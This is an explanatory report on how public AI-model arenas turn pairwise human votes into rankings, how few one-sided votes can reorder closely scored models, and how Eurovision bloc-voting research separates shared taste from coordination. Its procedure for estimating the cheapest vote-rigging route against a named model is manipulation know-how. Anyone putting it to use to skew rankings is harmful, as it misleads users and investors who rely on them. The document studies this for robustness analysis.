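# Bloc voting and manipulation in public leaderboards for AI models

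## How a public arena turns votes into a ranking

A public arena for AI models is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site pools the votes, fits a statistical model to them and publishes a ranking. The largest is Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed it LMArena. The team formed a company around it in 2025, according to Arena.

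An arena lets people ask their own questions and judge the models' answers. This complements multiple-choice tests, which measure accuracy against an answer key and, as Michigan Engineering (2025) points out, don't show how well a model handles open-ended requests with no single right answer.

In 2024, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models. By 22 November 2026, the text board alone held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Arena also ranks models at web search, reading images and documents, building websites, generating and editing images, and making video. It splits the text board by subject, and software questions account for 3,086,586 of the text votes. A newer group of boards covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026)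 dates the main agent board to 4 June 2026. That board scores behaviour during the task, such as retries and signs of user disapproval, and does not rely on preference votes alone, so much of what follows applies to it only in part.

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, describes a ranking that every major lab uses, run by a company with $100 million in annualised revenue. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, cite evidence that consumers, investors and AI companies treat arena rankings as a credible and financially significant signal of quality. That gives people a reason to interfere with the rankings, and how they might do so depends on how an arena turns votes into a ranking.

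### One comparison, from prompt to update

This report uses "comparison" for the basic unit: one prompt, two anonymous answers, one voter's judgement. Arena's own word is "battle".

A visitor types a prompt on any subject, and Arena's software draws two models from its pool. The current rulebook, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one of the two to be publicly available and at least 20% of comparisons to involve only public models. The rest can include unreleased models, which appear under code names. A public model typically has the same chance of selection as any other, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An earlier version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), cited extra appearances for new and leading models as an example.

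Both answers then appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor can ask follow-up questions, which the same two models answer until the visitor votes, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains.

The visitor has four options, including a win for the left answer, a win for the right answer and a tie. According to Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, a tie is recorded as one win for each model. This pulls the two models' scores towards each other, raising the weaker model's score and lowering the stronger one's. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, trace this treatment of ties to an analogy with drawn games in chess and argue for rethinking it.

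The meaning of the fourth option has been less settled. On the early site it was a button for "both are bad", and a forum thread on the AI platform Hugging Face, *Human level representation?*, quotes rating code that scored it like a tie, as half a win for each side. A vote for "both are bad" would therefore have moved the two models' scores closer together. Min and colleagues instead describe the fourth option as an abstention, which leaves the record unchanged.

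Arena shows the models' names after the visitor votes. According to its *FAQ*, it counts only votes cast before the names appear. The software then draws a new pair, and the visitor can vote in as many rounds as they like. Arena also offers a side-by-side mode in which visitors pick two named models, but it leaves those votes out of the ranking.

Since March 2026, Arena has also collected votes by turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons midway through. It began counting these votes on 12 May 2026. According to the changelog, they come with longer and harder prompts than usual and have two biases of their own. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

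### From votes to scores

Arena's first ranking used Elo, the system that chess federations use. Elo updates after every game by a simple rule:

new score = old score + step × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. A win over a strong opponent moves the score a lot because the formula predicted a loss. The step size is adjustable and, as Michigan Engineering notes, determines how drastically one win or loss changes the ranking. Later results also count more than earlier ones, which suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, much better than it suits a fixed AI model.

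So Arena switched to a method that takes the whole record of votes at once. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each AI model one number, its Bradley-Terry score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the formula implies that the natural logarithm of those odds equals a − b. Because predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, adding 100 to every score on the board would change no prediction. Leading models score around 1,500 only by convention.

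The scores a and b can't be observed directly, so the software estimates them from the votes by maximum likelihood. It starts with any trial set of scores and uses the formula to calculate the probability of each recorded vote. The product of these probabilities measures how well the scores fit the record, and the software adjusts the scores until the product is as large as possible. At that point, each model's actual number of wins equals the number the formula predicts, given the opponents it met. For example, a model that won 5,200 of its 10,000 comparisons gets the score that makes its expected total 5,200. The same win record therefore gives a higher score against strong opponents than against weak ones.

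Arena gives extra weight to models with fewer comparisons. According to its rules, this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates. It can also add terms to the formula to adjust for things other than the quality of an answer. One set adjusts for style, such as length, and two more, new in May 2026, account for the biases in the converted chats. LMArena has published the ranking code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, so outsiders can rerun the calculation on the portion of votes the company releases.

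The formula has no term for who voted. A vote is a vote, whoever cast it and however many others they cast that day.

### What a lead is worth

Arenas convert raw Bradley-Terry scores to a scale borrowed from chess before publishing them. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so one unit of log-odds equals 400 / 2.303, or about 174 points. Many reports still call these points "Elo", though arenas no longer use the Elo update rule.

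Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the first-ranked model on Arena beat the twentieth 58% of the time. The odds are 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38. The natural logarithm of that is 0.32, which multiplied by 174 gives a lead of about 56 points. Over the nineteen steps from first place to twentieth, the average gap is just under 3 points.

This report uses "rank gap" to mean the difference in points between two models in neighbouring places. The gap is very small. A model 3 points ahead of its neighbour should win about 504 comparisons out of 1,000.

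| Lead in points | Expected share of wins | Where such a lead occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.4% | Typical rank gap near the top, early 2026 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 1st over 2nd, 22 November 2026 |
| 34 | 54.9% | 1st over 15th, 22 November 2026 |
| 56 | 58.0% | 1st over 20th, early 2026 |
| 222 | 78.2% | 1st over a small open model, Granite 4.1 8B, 22 November 2026 |
| 400 | 90.9% | The definition of the scale |

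The top of the leaderboard has, if anything, become more crowded since March. On Arena's text board of 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493, an average gap of 2.4 points between adjacent ranks. Most of the difference was among the first few models. From sixth place to fifteenth the average gap was 1.2 points, and some adjacent models had the same rounded score.

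A 55% win rate over millions of users is a real preference, so the models are not necessarily interchangeable. But the votes do not show a clear difference in quality between the models ranked 8th and 12th.

### Margins of error

Each score is an estimate that would differ slightly with a different set of voters. Arena therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If Arena collected new votes many times and recomputed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. The older software calculated the intervals by bootstrap, recomputing the scores from many random resamplings of the votes. Arena-Rank uses a direct formula, which is much faster.

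On 3 August 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's boards by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1,509 ± 6 points on 17,799 votes. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1,505 ± 4 on 67,203 votes, and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 was third with 1,502 ± 4 on 54,781. All three intervals include the range from 1,503 to 1,506, so the votes did not settle which model was best. Five weeks later, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,507 ± 5 on 27,189 votes.

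These margins follow roughly from the number of votes. If a model has taken part in n fairly even comparisons against opponents whose scores are known exactly, the standard error of its log-odds is about 2/√n, which makes the 95% margin about 680/√n points. That gives ±5 for 17,799 votes and ±3 for 67,203. Arena's published margins are about a point wider, presumably because the opponents' scores are also estimates.

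The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. The text board has 9.24 million votes on 427 models, and each vote compares two models, so the average model has about 43,000 votes and a margin of at least ±3 points. That is larger than the average gap between adjacent ranks near the top. Narrowing one model's margin to ±1 would take more than 460,000 votes on that model.

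Rankings are less certain for new models. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. At 1,000 votes, the rule gives a margin of about ±22 points. For a model with 1,505 points in late November 2026, that margin would have covered every rank from first to somewhere below 26th.

Arena deals with this by publishing two ranks. The raw rank sorts models by score, without ties. The rank spread runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds its lower limit. In the August figures, the third-placed model's best possible rank was first, and the leader's worst was third or lower. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

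Checking whether two intervals overlap is a cautious test. Intervals of ±6 and ±4 overlap until the scores are 10 points apart, but if the two estimates are independent, the margin on the difference between them is only about 7 points (the square root of 6² + 4²). A gap of 8 or 9 points would therefore look like a tie even though the votes supported a real difference. For choosing between two particular models, the difference between their scores, with its own margin, is a better guide than whether the intervals overlap.

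Most people quote the raw rank, which is unstable. In the week to 22 November, IT之家 reported Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh place with 1,503 points, while Arena's page dated 22 November listed it in eighth with 1,502.

### Why a vote between two models moves the others

The condition that predicted wins must equal actual wins ties all the scores together, which matters a great deal for manipulation.

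Suppose an arena has three models, A, B and C. A and B have been compared 100 times and won 50 each. B and C have been compared 100 times and won 50 each. A and C have never been compared. The only scores that fit this record are equal for all three models.

Now ten more visitors compare B with C, and all ten prefer C. C has now won 60 of its 110 comparisons with B, so its odds of beating B are 1.2 to 1 and its score moves 32 points ahead of B's. A's record against B is still 50–50, so A's score still equals B's and is also 32 points behind C's. Ten votes on comparisons that did not include A have moved it from a tie for first to a tie for last.

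Ten votes have a far smaller effect on a real board, where each score depends on many earlier results. Each model on Arena has met many others, typically tens to hundreds of times per pair, according to Hays and colleagues. The models' scores still depend on one another, though. Min and colleagues state that once an arena has collected enough votes, any new vote can affect the ranking of a model that was not in the comparison. Someone can therefore raise a model's rank without voting for it, by voting against the model ranked just above it. The number of votes needed depends mainly on the rank gap and on how many votes the models already have.

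### What the margins leave out

A confidence interval covers only random sampling error. The calculation assumes that each vote is an honest and independent judgement, and it takes the mix of voters, prompts and models as given. If any of that is wrong, the published score is skewed, and more votes of the same kind will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

The skew can come from coordinated voting, in which people follow a shared plan to change a chosen model's rank, regardless of the quality of the answers. It can also come from the companies that make the models, which decide which versions to enter and, for unreleased ones, which results become public. Finally, it can come from a bloc, a group of voters who favour the same candidate more than other voters do, even if every member votes honestly and none has spoken to another.

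## Working out how many votes would move a model

Anyone can estimate how many votes would change a ranking without knowing whether someone has tried to change it. The estimate uses each model's published score, confidence interval and number of comparisons. If a few hundred votes would swap two models, their order is weak evidence about which is better, even if every voter was honest.

### What one vote is worth

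Suppose a model has won 10,000 of 20,000 comparisons, all against opponents about as strong as itself. A group of voters then gives it 200 extra wins, which raises its odds of winning from 1 to 10,200/10,000, or 1.02. The natural logarithm of 1.02 is 0.0198, and multiplying that by 174 gives a rise of about 3.4 points.

In early 2026, when adjacent models near the top were typically 3 points apart, 200 votes would have moved a model up roughly one place. That November, adjacent models between sixth and fifteenth place were 1.2 points apart, so the same number of votes would have moved a model up nearly three places.

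In general, extra wins raise a model's score by about 174 × (extra wins ÷ existing wins), and extra losses lower it by about 174 × (extra losses ÷ existing losses). A leading model usually has fewer losses than wins, so lowering its score takes fewer votes than raising it by the same amount.

The rule treats all opponents as equally strong, but in a full Bradley-Terry fit, as under Elo, a surprising result counts for more. If a model has a 90% chance of beating a weak opponent, losing to that opponent counts nine times as much as winning.

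The table applies the rule to models that win half their comparisons.

| Comparisons so far | 95% margin of error | Rise from 200 extra wins | Extra wins needed for 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±22 points | 58 points | 9 |
| 5,000 | ±10 points | 13 points | 44 |
| 20,000 | ±5 points | 3.4 points | 174 |
| 43,000 (text board average) | ±3 points | 1.6 points | 375 |

A 3-point shift is within the margin of error in every row, so the win total alone would not reveal it. In the 20,000-comparison example, honest voters would have split the 200 extra votes about evenly, so the group has added about 100 more wins than expected. The win total of such a model has a standard deviation of about 71, so chance alone would produce an excess of 100 or more about 8% of the time.

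The number of one-sided votes needed to move a model by its whole margin of error is about twice the square root of its number of comparisons. For a model with 20,000 comparisons, that is about 280 votes.

### Votes and prompts

Voters can't choose which two models will answer them. Someone who wants to raise one model's ranking has to keep submitting prompts until that model appears, and then recognise its answer. Manipulating the ranking therefore takes many more prompts than votes.

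Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated both numbers in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The team included Arena staff, who supplied a simulator that ran on 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker recognised the target model with 95% accuracy, voted for it whenever it seemed to be present and otherwise did not vote. The simulator recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 prompts and recorded when the target reached the desired place.

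| Target model | Comparisons so far | Move | Votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19,307 | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The ratio of prompts to votes is about 65 in most rows because the board had 129 models and each comparison uses two of them. If each model is equally likely to be chosen, a given model appears in one of every 64 or 65 comparisons.

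In the simulation, a long record of comparisons also made a model harder to move. GPT-4o had by far the most comparisons among the top five, and it took 3,125 votes to push it from third place to fourth. GPT-4o mini, with a quarter as many comparisons, fell from fourth to fifth after 163. Pushing the leader down to second took 557 votes, while lifting the runner-up past it took 696. Mistakes in recognising the target model made little difference. Lifting LLaMA 13B by 50 places took 1,246 votes with perfect recognition and 1,383 with 90% accuracy.

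Papers on this subject use the word "vote" for different quantities, which can make their results look far apart. Min and colleagues state that raising a low-ranked model by one place takes more than 10,000 votes under this kind of attack. They explain in a footnote that their "votes" are what Huang, Nasr and colleagues call interactions, meaning all the prompts an attacker submits. The same one-place rise takes only 126 votes for LLaMA 13B if one counts just the comparisons in which the attacker voted for it.

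The counts in the table describe a 2024 board. By November 2026 the text board listed 427 models. If all of them had equal chances of selection, each would appear in about one comparison in 214, and casting 696 votes on a given model would take almost 150,000 prompts. The leaders are also closer together now. On 22 November 2026 the top model was 7 points ahead of second place. By the rule above, a model with 20,000 comparisons needs about 410 extra wins to close a gap of that size, and 696 would raise it by roughly 12 points.

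However, equal chances are a poor assumption for new models. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 automated prompts to the live site on 13 October 2024, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model released two days later, together wrote 20% of the answers, split evenly, so each version appeared in about one comparison out of five. At that rate, 696 votes would take about 3,500 prompts instead of 45,000.

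A new model is easier to manipulate because it has few comparisons, so each vote counts for more, and because its extra appearances give an attacker more chances to vote on it. Attackers can also waste fewer prompts by voting on comparisons that do not include the target, as Min and colleagues do in their more efficient strategies.

### How the cost grows with the board

Under the rule for extra wins, the number of votes needed to close a given gap is a fixed share of a model's comparisons. A model with twice as many comparisons needs twice as many votes to close the same gap.

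Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested whether a leaderboard's size affects how far a fixed share of its votes can move a model. They took a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, shrank it to a quarter of its size and enlarged it to twice its size. Each time, they gave a simulated attacker control of about 10% of the votes. The number of places gained hardly changed, with no significant trend across sizes for either of their voting strategies. The number of votes needed for a given rise therefore grows roughly in line with the number of votes on the board.

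Fleisig and colleagues built the larger sets by resampling existing votes, so the score gaps between ranks stayed about the same. Real boards also add models as they grow, which narrows the gaps if scores stay in the same range. The number of votes needed to move a model on a real board may therefore grow more slowly than the board's total vote count.

In the same data, a rise of two or three places took under 2% of all votes, or about 2,000. That figure includes votes on the many comparisons without the target model, so it is closer to Huang, Nasr and colleagues' count of prompts than to their count of votes. Two percent of the 9.24 million votes on Arena's text board would be about 185,000. Fleisig and colleagues put its smaller boards, such as those for code and search, at around 100,000 votes, and 2% of that would be about 2,000. A company that couldn't gather enough votes to move its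 model on the main board might still be able to on a specialised one.

Linear growth also means that the effect of a single campaign fades. The 200 extra wins that raised a model by 3.4 points at 20,000 comparisons raise it by only about 1.7 points once honest voters have brought the total to 40,000. To hold the position, the group would have to keep supplying the same share of new votes. But a temporary rise may be all the group wants, since a launch gets most of its publicity in the first weeks, when the model has the fewest comparisons.

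How far votes can move a model also depends on where it starts. Fleisig and colleagues tested eleven characteristics of each model as predictors of how far strategic votes could lift it. By far the best predictor was the number of other models within 50 points above it, with a coefficient of 0.355. The next best, how much the model's win rate varied between opponents, had a coefficient of 0.080. Together the eleven accounted for 66% of the variation. With only 55 models, some of that fit is probably due to chance, but the main result is to be expected, because a model just below a tight cluster can pass many rivals by gaining a few points. Command R, for example, rose from 41st place to 21st, while a few models moved only one or two places under any form of manipulation.

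Hays and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of companies that enter the same model more than once. The models that gained the most places had scores close to those of several others.

On Arena's text board of 22 November, a second-placed model with 20,000 comparisons would have needed about 410 extra wins to take first place. A fifteenth-placed model with the same number of comparisons would have needed about 640 extra wins to pass nine rivals and reach sixth, or roughly 70 votes per place.

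### Rankings that change without an attacker

Close scores make a ranking fragile even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one could delete from an arena's record and still change the model in first place. (This is a different Huang from the one who led the simulations of attackers.)

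Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates which votes have the most effect and then checks the result. It gives every vote a weight of 1 and calculates how a small reduction in each weight would change the gap between two models. From this it estimates the effect of removing each vote entirely, deletes the few votes that contribute most to the models' current order, and refits the whole ranking without them. Because of the refit, every reversal found this way is real, but the method can miss others, for instance when several votes have a large effect together but little effect individually. For a set of about 50,000 votes, the check took under three minutes on a laptop-class processor.

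In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes moved the second-placed model into first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the second-placed one had lost two comparisons to much weaker models. In one, a visitor asked how to make installable Python classes and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B. In the other, a computer science student asked for C++ project ideas and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Surprising losses like these have the most weight in a Bradley-Terry fit. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer each time.

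Further down the ranking, deleting three votes changed which models made the top five. Deleting one vote swapped 10th and 11th place, and deleting a different one swapped 20th and 21st.

Huang, Shen and colleagues repeated the check with Arena's interval-based ranks, which let several models share first place. They counted it as a change when any model joined or left the top group.

| Arena (human votes) | Votes in the set | Deletions that change first place by score | Deletions that change the top group by interval |
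|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

Ranking models by interval makes most, but not all, leaderboards harder to change by deleting votes. On Search Arena, changing the top group took fewer deletions than changing the leader.

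MT-bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and most of the judges were graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and skilled judges may explain why its ranking is so much harder to overturn. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and a leaderboard with six models will usually have wider gaps between scores than one with dozens, whoever the judges are. The researchers' own test on Chatbot Arena supports this explanation. They had to delete 2 votes to overturn the leader when every model was included, 38 after removing the second-placed model, and 63 after removing the second- to fifth-placed models.

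Deleting two of the 57,477 votes was enough to change the top model, mostly because the leader was barely ahead of another version of the same model. The set covers 64 models, so the average model had about 1,800 comparisons and a margin of error of about ±16 points, and the votes had never clearly separated the top two. The result also depends on choosing the right votes to delete. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. The same problem occurs outside AI. Deleting 17 games from a record of 109,892 professional basketball games was enough to change the top team.

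An operator can use the deletion counts as a rough lower limit on how many votes an attacker would need. An outsider can't delete votes, but when two models are evenly matched, adding a win helps a model about as much as deleting a loss. However, the researchers could pick the most influential votes in the whole record, while an attacker can only vote on the pairs the site offers.

Careless voters are another possible source of error. Zhao and colleagues treated the ranking from a public set of 55,000 Arena votes as correct, replaced some of the votes with random ones and tracked three models.

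| Model | Original place | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, one model rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was, as expected from votes that favour no model. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, so a true win rate of 55% becomes 54.5%, and a lead of 35 points shrinks to about 31. This shrinkage alone would not change the order, but random votes also add noise, which moved the models. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so their places were already uncertain.

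The experiment is small, and Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many real voters are careless. But it shows that careless votes and coordinated ones have different effects. In another run, the same share of votes came from a simulated attacker who voted for the target model whenever they detected it. Llama 2 7B rose from 21st to 17th and Mistral 7B from 36th to 29th. Careless votes also slightly reduce the number of votes an attacker needs, because they narrow the rating gaps between models.

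### Estimating the margin on a published board

The arithmetic above reduces to a short procedure that needs only the public leaderboard.

1. List the models in order, with each one's score, confidence interval and number of comparisons.
2. Work out the gap between each pair of neighbours, and the margin of error on that gap. The margin is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two published margins. If the gap is smaller than this, the votes have not settled the order.
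3. Divide the gap in points by 347. The result is roughly the share of a model's comparisons that would have to arrive as extra one-sided votes to reverse the pair. Multiply it by each model's number of comparisons, and take the smaller answer as the cheapest route.
4. Convert votes into prompts by dividing by the share of comparisons in which the chosen model appears.

The figure 347 is twice 174 and assumes equal numbers of wins and losses. If the arena publishes win counts, applying the earlier rule to the actual wins or losses is more accurate.

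Claude Fable 5 was in first place on Arena's text board of 3 August 2026 and had about 18,000 comparisons. The next two models, versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, had about 67,000 and 55,000.

| Pair | Gap | Margin on the gap | Share of comparisons | Cheapest way to reverse the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 4 points | ±7 points | 1.2% | About 205 votes against Claude Fable 5 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 3 points | ±6 points | 0.9% | About 475 votes for Claude Opus 4.7 |

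Both gaps are smaller than their margins of error, so further honest votes could have reversed either pair. The leader, Claude Fable 5, was the easiest target for an attacker because it was new and had the shortest record. It collected about 270 votes a day over the next five weeks, so 205 votes against it amounted to less than one day's votes. The number of prompts an attacker would have needed depends heavily on how often the site showed the model. If it appeared in one comparison in 214, the attack would have taken about 44,000 prompts, and if it appeared in one in five, about 1,000. The arena's operator knows the real rate and can calculate the number exactly.

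An operator with the full vote log can refit the ranking with votes added or removed, as Huang, Shen and colleagues do. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends estimates of each vote's influence to objectives specific to leaderboards. Outsiders can do the same only with the released votes. These contain fewer comparisons per model than the live board, so outsiders will usually underestimate how many votes it would take to reverse the order of two models.

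## Telling shared taste from organised voting: the evidence from televotes

A few hundred one-sided votes can move a model several places, but the totals don't show whether the voters followed a plan or simply like the same kind of answer. Researchers have studied the same problem for about thirty years in the Eurovision Song Contest, in which European countries and a few others each enter a song and award points to one another's entries.

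The contest suits the problem because the same countries judge one another every year while the songs change. If Denmark gives Sweden a high score in one year, Sweden may only have sent a good song, and then most other countries will have scored it highly too. But if Denmark scores Sweden higher than other voters do for fifteen years, something lasting about the two countries must be part of the reason. A group of voters who share a lasting preference of this kind is called a bloc.

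### From phone calls to points

Since 1975 each country in Eurovision has given its ten favourite songs 12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, a total of 58 whatever the country's size. Only the order matters, so a song that wins a country's phone vote by a single call gets the same 12 points as one that gets half of all the calls.

The organisers have changed several times who does the ranking.

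| Years | Who ranked the songs in the final |
|---|---|
| 1975–1996 | Juries |
| 1997 | Juries in 20 countries, phone votes in five |
| 1998–2008 | Mostly phone and text votes, with juries mainly as a backup |
| 2009–2015 | Juries and the public, merged into one set of points per country |
| 2016–2025 | Juries and the public, each with its own set of points |
| Since 2026 | The same, with seven jurors per country instead of five |

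How jury and public votes are combined affects how much a jury can offset a bloc. Between 2013 and 2015, each country's jury and public both ranked every song, and the country awarded one set of points based on the combined ranking. A song that came first with the public and last with the jury landed in the middle and often got nothing. Since 2016, the same song has kept its 12 public points, and the jury can only withhold its own. Italy's song in 2015 would have had 366 points from the public vote alone, but finished with 292. In the EBU's *Eurovision Song Contest voting set for massive change* (2016), the organisers gave suspense and transparency as the reasons for separating the two sets of points.

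Since 2023, viewers in countries that don't take part have also voted online, and their votes count together as one extra country called "Rest of the World". With 35 countries in the 2026 final, the juries awarded 35 sets of points and the public 36. A song could get at most 408 points from the juries and 420 from the public.

### Comparing the votes with chance

Derek Gatherer devised one of the simplest tests for a bloc, which compares the real points with the points that random voting would produce. Mantzaris, Rein and Hopkins (2017), in *Examining collusion and voting biases between countries during the Eurovision Song Contest*, set out the steps. To test whether Cyprus favours Greece over a five-year period, for example:

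1. Average the points that Cyprus gave Greece in those five years.
2. For each year, draw a random rank for Greece among the songs Cyprus could vote for, with every rank equally likely, and convert it to points. First place is worth 12, and eleventh place or lower is worth nothing.
3. Average the five random scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and find the average that only 5% of the simulated results exceed.
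5. If the real average is above that threshold, treat the preference as more than chance.

If Cyprus can choose among 24 songs, random voting gives Greece an average of 58 / 24, or about 2.4 points a year. The threshold for a five-year average is a little over 5 points a year. A single 12 could easily be luck, so it helps to average several years. Luck would not easily produce a five-year average of 8.

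Gatherer applied the test to the contests from 1975 to 2005. Greece and Cyprus gave each other more points than random voting would explain, and so did Nordic pairs such as Sweden and Denmark. Mantzaris and colleagues extended the period to 1957–2017 by simulating each of the older scoring rules, including the one under which each country distributed ten single points. They also separated pairs in which both countries exceeded the threshold from pairs in which only one did. They found regional clusters that followed geography and culture.

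The paper uses "collusion" for any two countries that give each other significantly high scores. The label is statistical, so it could apply to two countries without any agreement between their broadcasters, juries or viewers.

The test also produces many false alarms when applied to every pair. Forty countries make 1,560 combinations of voter and performer, and a 5% threshold would flag about 78 of them even if everyone voted at random. Requiring a high score in both directions cuts that to about two of the 780 pairs of countries.

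A more serious problem is that the random-voting benchmark ignores how good the songs are. A country that sends strong songs five years in a row will get more than 5 points a year from many voters, and the test will flag all of those voters. So the simulation can show that points aren't random, but it can't distinguish a country favoured by one neighbour from one favoured by the whole continent. That requires comparing, for example, Cyprus's scores for Greece with everyone else's scores for Greece.

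### Measuring the preference within each pair

Blangiardo and Baio (2018), in *Evidence of bias in the Eurovision song contest*, fitted a regression with a separate term for each pair of voting and performing countries. They used the finals from 1998 to 2012, in which 48 countries voted and 43 performed, giving 1,937 pairs with up to fifteen finals each.

Their model predicts the chance that a voting country gives a song more than a given number of points:

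log-odds of more than s points = year + language + type of act + pair term − cut-off for s

The cut-off is higher for 10 points than for 3 because fewer songs get 10. The pair term is the quantity of interest. If Denmark's term for Sweden is higher than Spain's, Denmark is more likely than Spain to give the same Swedish song at least 3 points, at least 10 points, and so on for each score on the scale.

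A pair that has met in only two finals offers very little evidence, so the model does not estimate each pair term on its own. It treats the terms as draws from bell curves, and sets the centre of each pair's curve from general information:

centre = overall average + shared border + migration + regional taste

The estimate for a pair with few finals stays close to its centre, while the estimate for a pair with fifteen finals can move well away from it. This "hierarchical" part of the method guards against treating a single chance 12 as evidence of a friendship. It also makes the method cautious, since it pulls unusual preferences towards the average.

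For the regional part, the software sorted the voting countries into groups by how they voted. Blangiardo and Baio did not enter any Balkan or Soviet grouping by hand. Four groups fitted better than three or five. One held the countries of the former Yugoslavia, along with Austria and Switzerland, and another covered mostly central and southern Europe. The last two, which the software separated less clearly, held the former Soviet countries and northern Europe.

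| Factor | Effect on the log-odds (95% interval) | Odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared border | 1.21 (1.00 to 1.43) | × 3.4 |
| Migration, per unit of the paper's measure | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.13) | × 1.1 |
| Solo female singer, compared with a group | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | × 1.3 |
| Own language, compared with English | −0.13 (−0.26 to −0.01) | × 0.9 |

Among 24 songs, an average song has a 1 in 24 chance of getting 12 points from a given country. The border effect multiplies the odds by 3.4, which raises that chance to about 1 in 8 and the song's expected score from that country from 2.4 points to about 5. A country with five neighbours in the contest could expect about 13 extra points, which is enough to decide a close final but small next to a winning total of several hundred.

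To find favouritism, Blangiardo and Baio put all the pair terms on a common scale and looked for any more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average. Denmark's term for Sweden almost certainly exceeded that threshold. Cyprus and Albania substantially favoured Greece, and Germany substantially favoured Turkey. Blangiardo and Baio found no discrimination when they applied the same threshold below the average, as no pair had more than a 75% probability of lying below it. Albania came closest to being generally unpopular, with many voters scoring it below average, but no single country stood out as hostile.

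The lack of discrimination is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring system records strong liking in detail but hardly records dislike. With 24 songs and ten scores to hand out, 14 songs get nothing, so a country that dislikes Albania gives it the same zero as a country that has no opinion.

The model also has no term for the quality of a particular song, or for how popular a performing country is with everyone, so some of that popularity ends up in the pair terms. Greece had above-average terms from a very large set of voters, which may reflect emigration across Europe, as Blangiardo and Baio suggest, but could also mean that Greece sent good songs. If the model had a term for each song, the pair term would measure only how much one group of voters favours a candidate beyond its general popularity, which is a group term. An arena can estimate the same quantity for its own groups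 of voters.

### Shared culture or a deal

Almost everyone who has studied Eurovision points agrees that there are blocs. Gad Yair described a Western, a Mediterranean and a Northern bloc in 1995. People disagree about why neighbouring countries give each other high scores. Some think the countries trade votes, while others think their people like each other's songs because they share languages, pop stars and radio stations.

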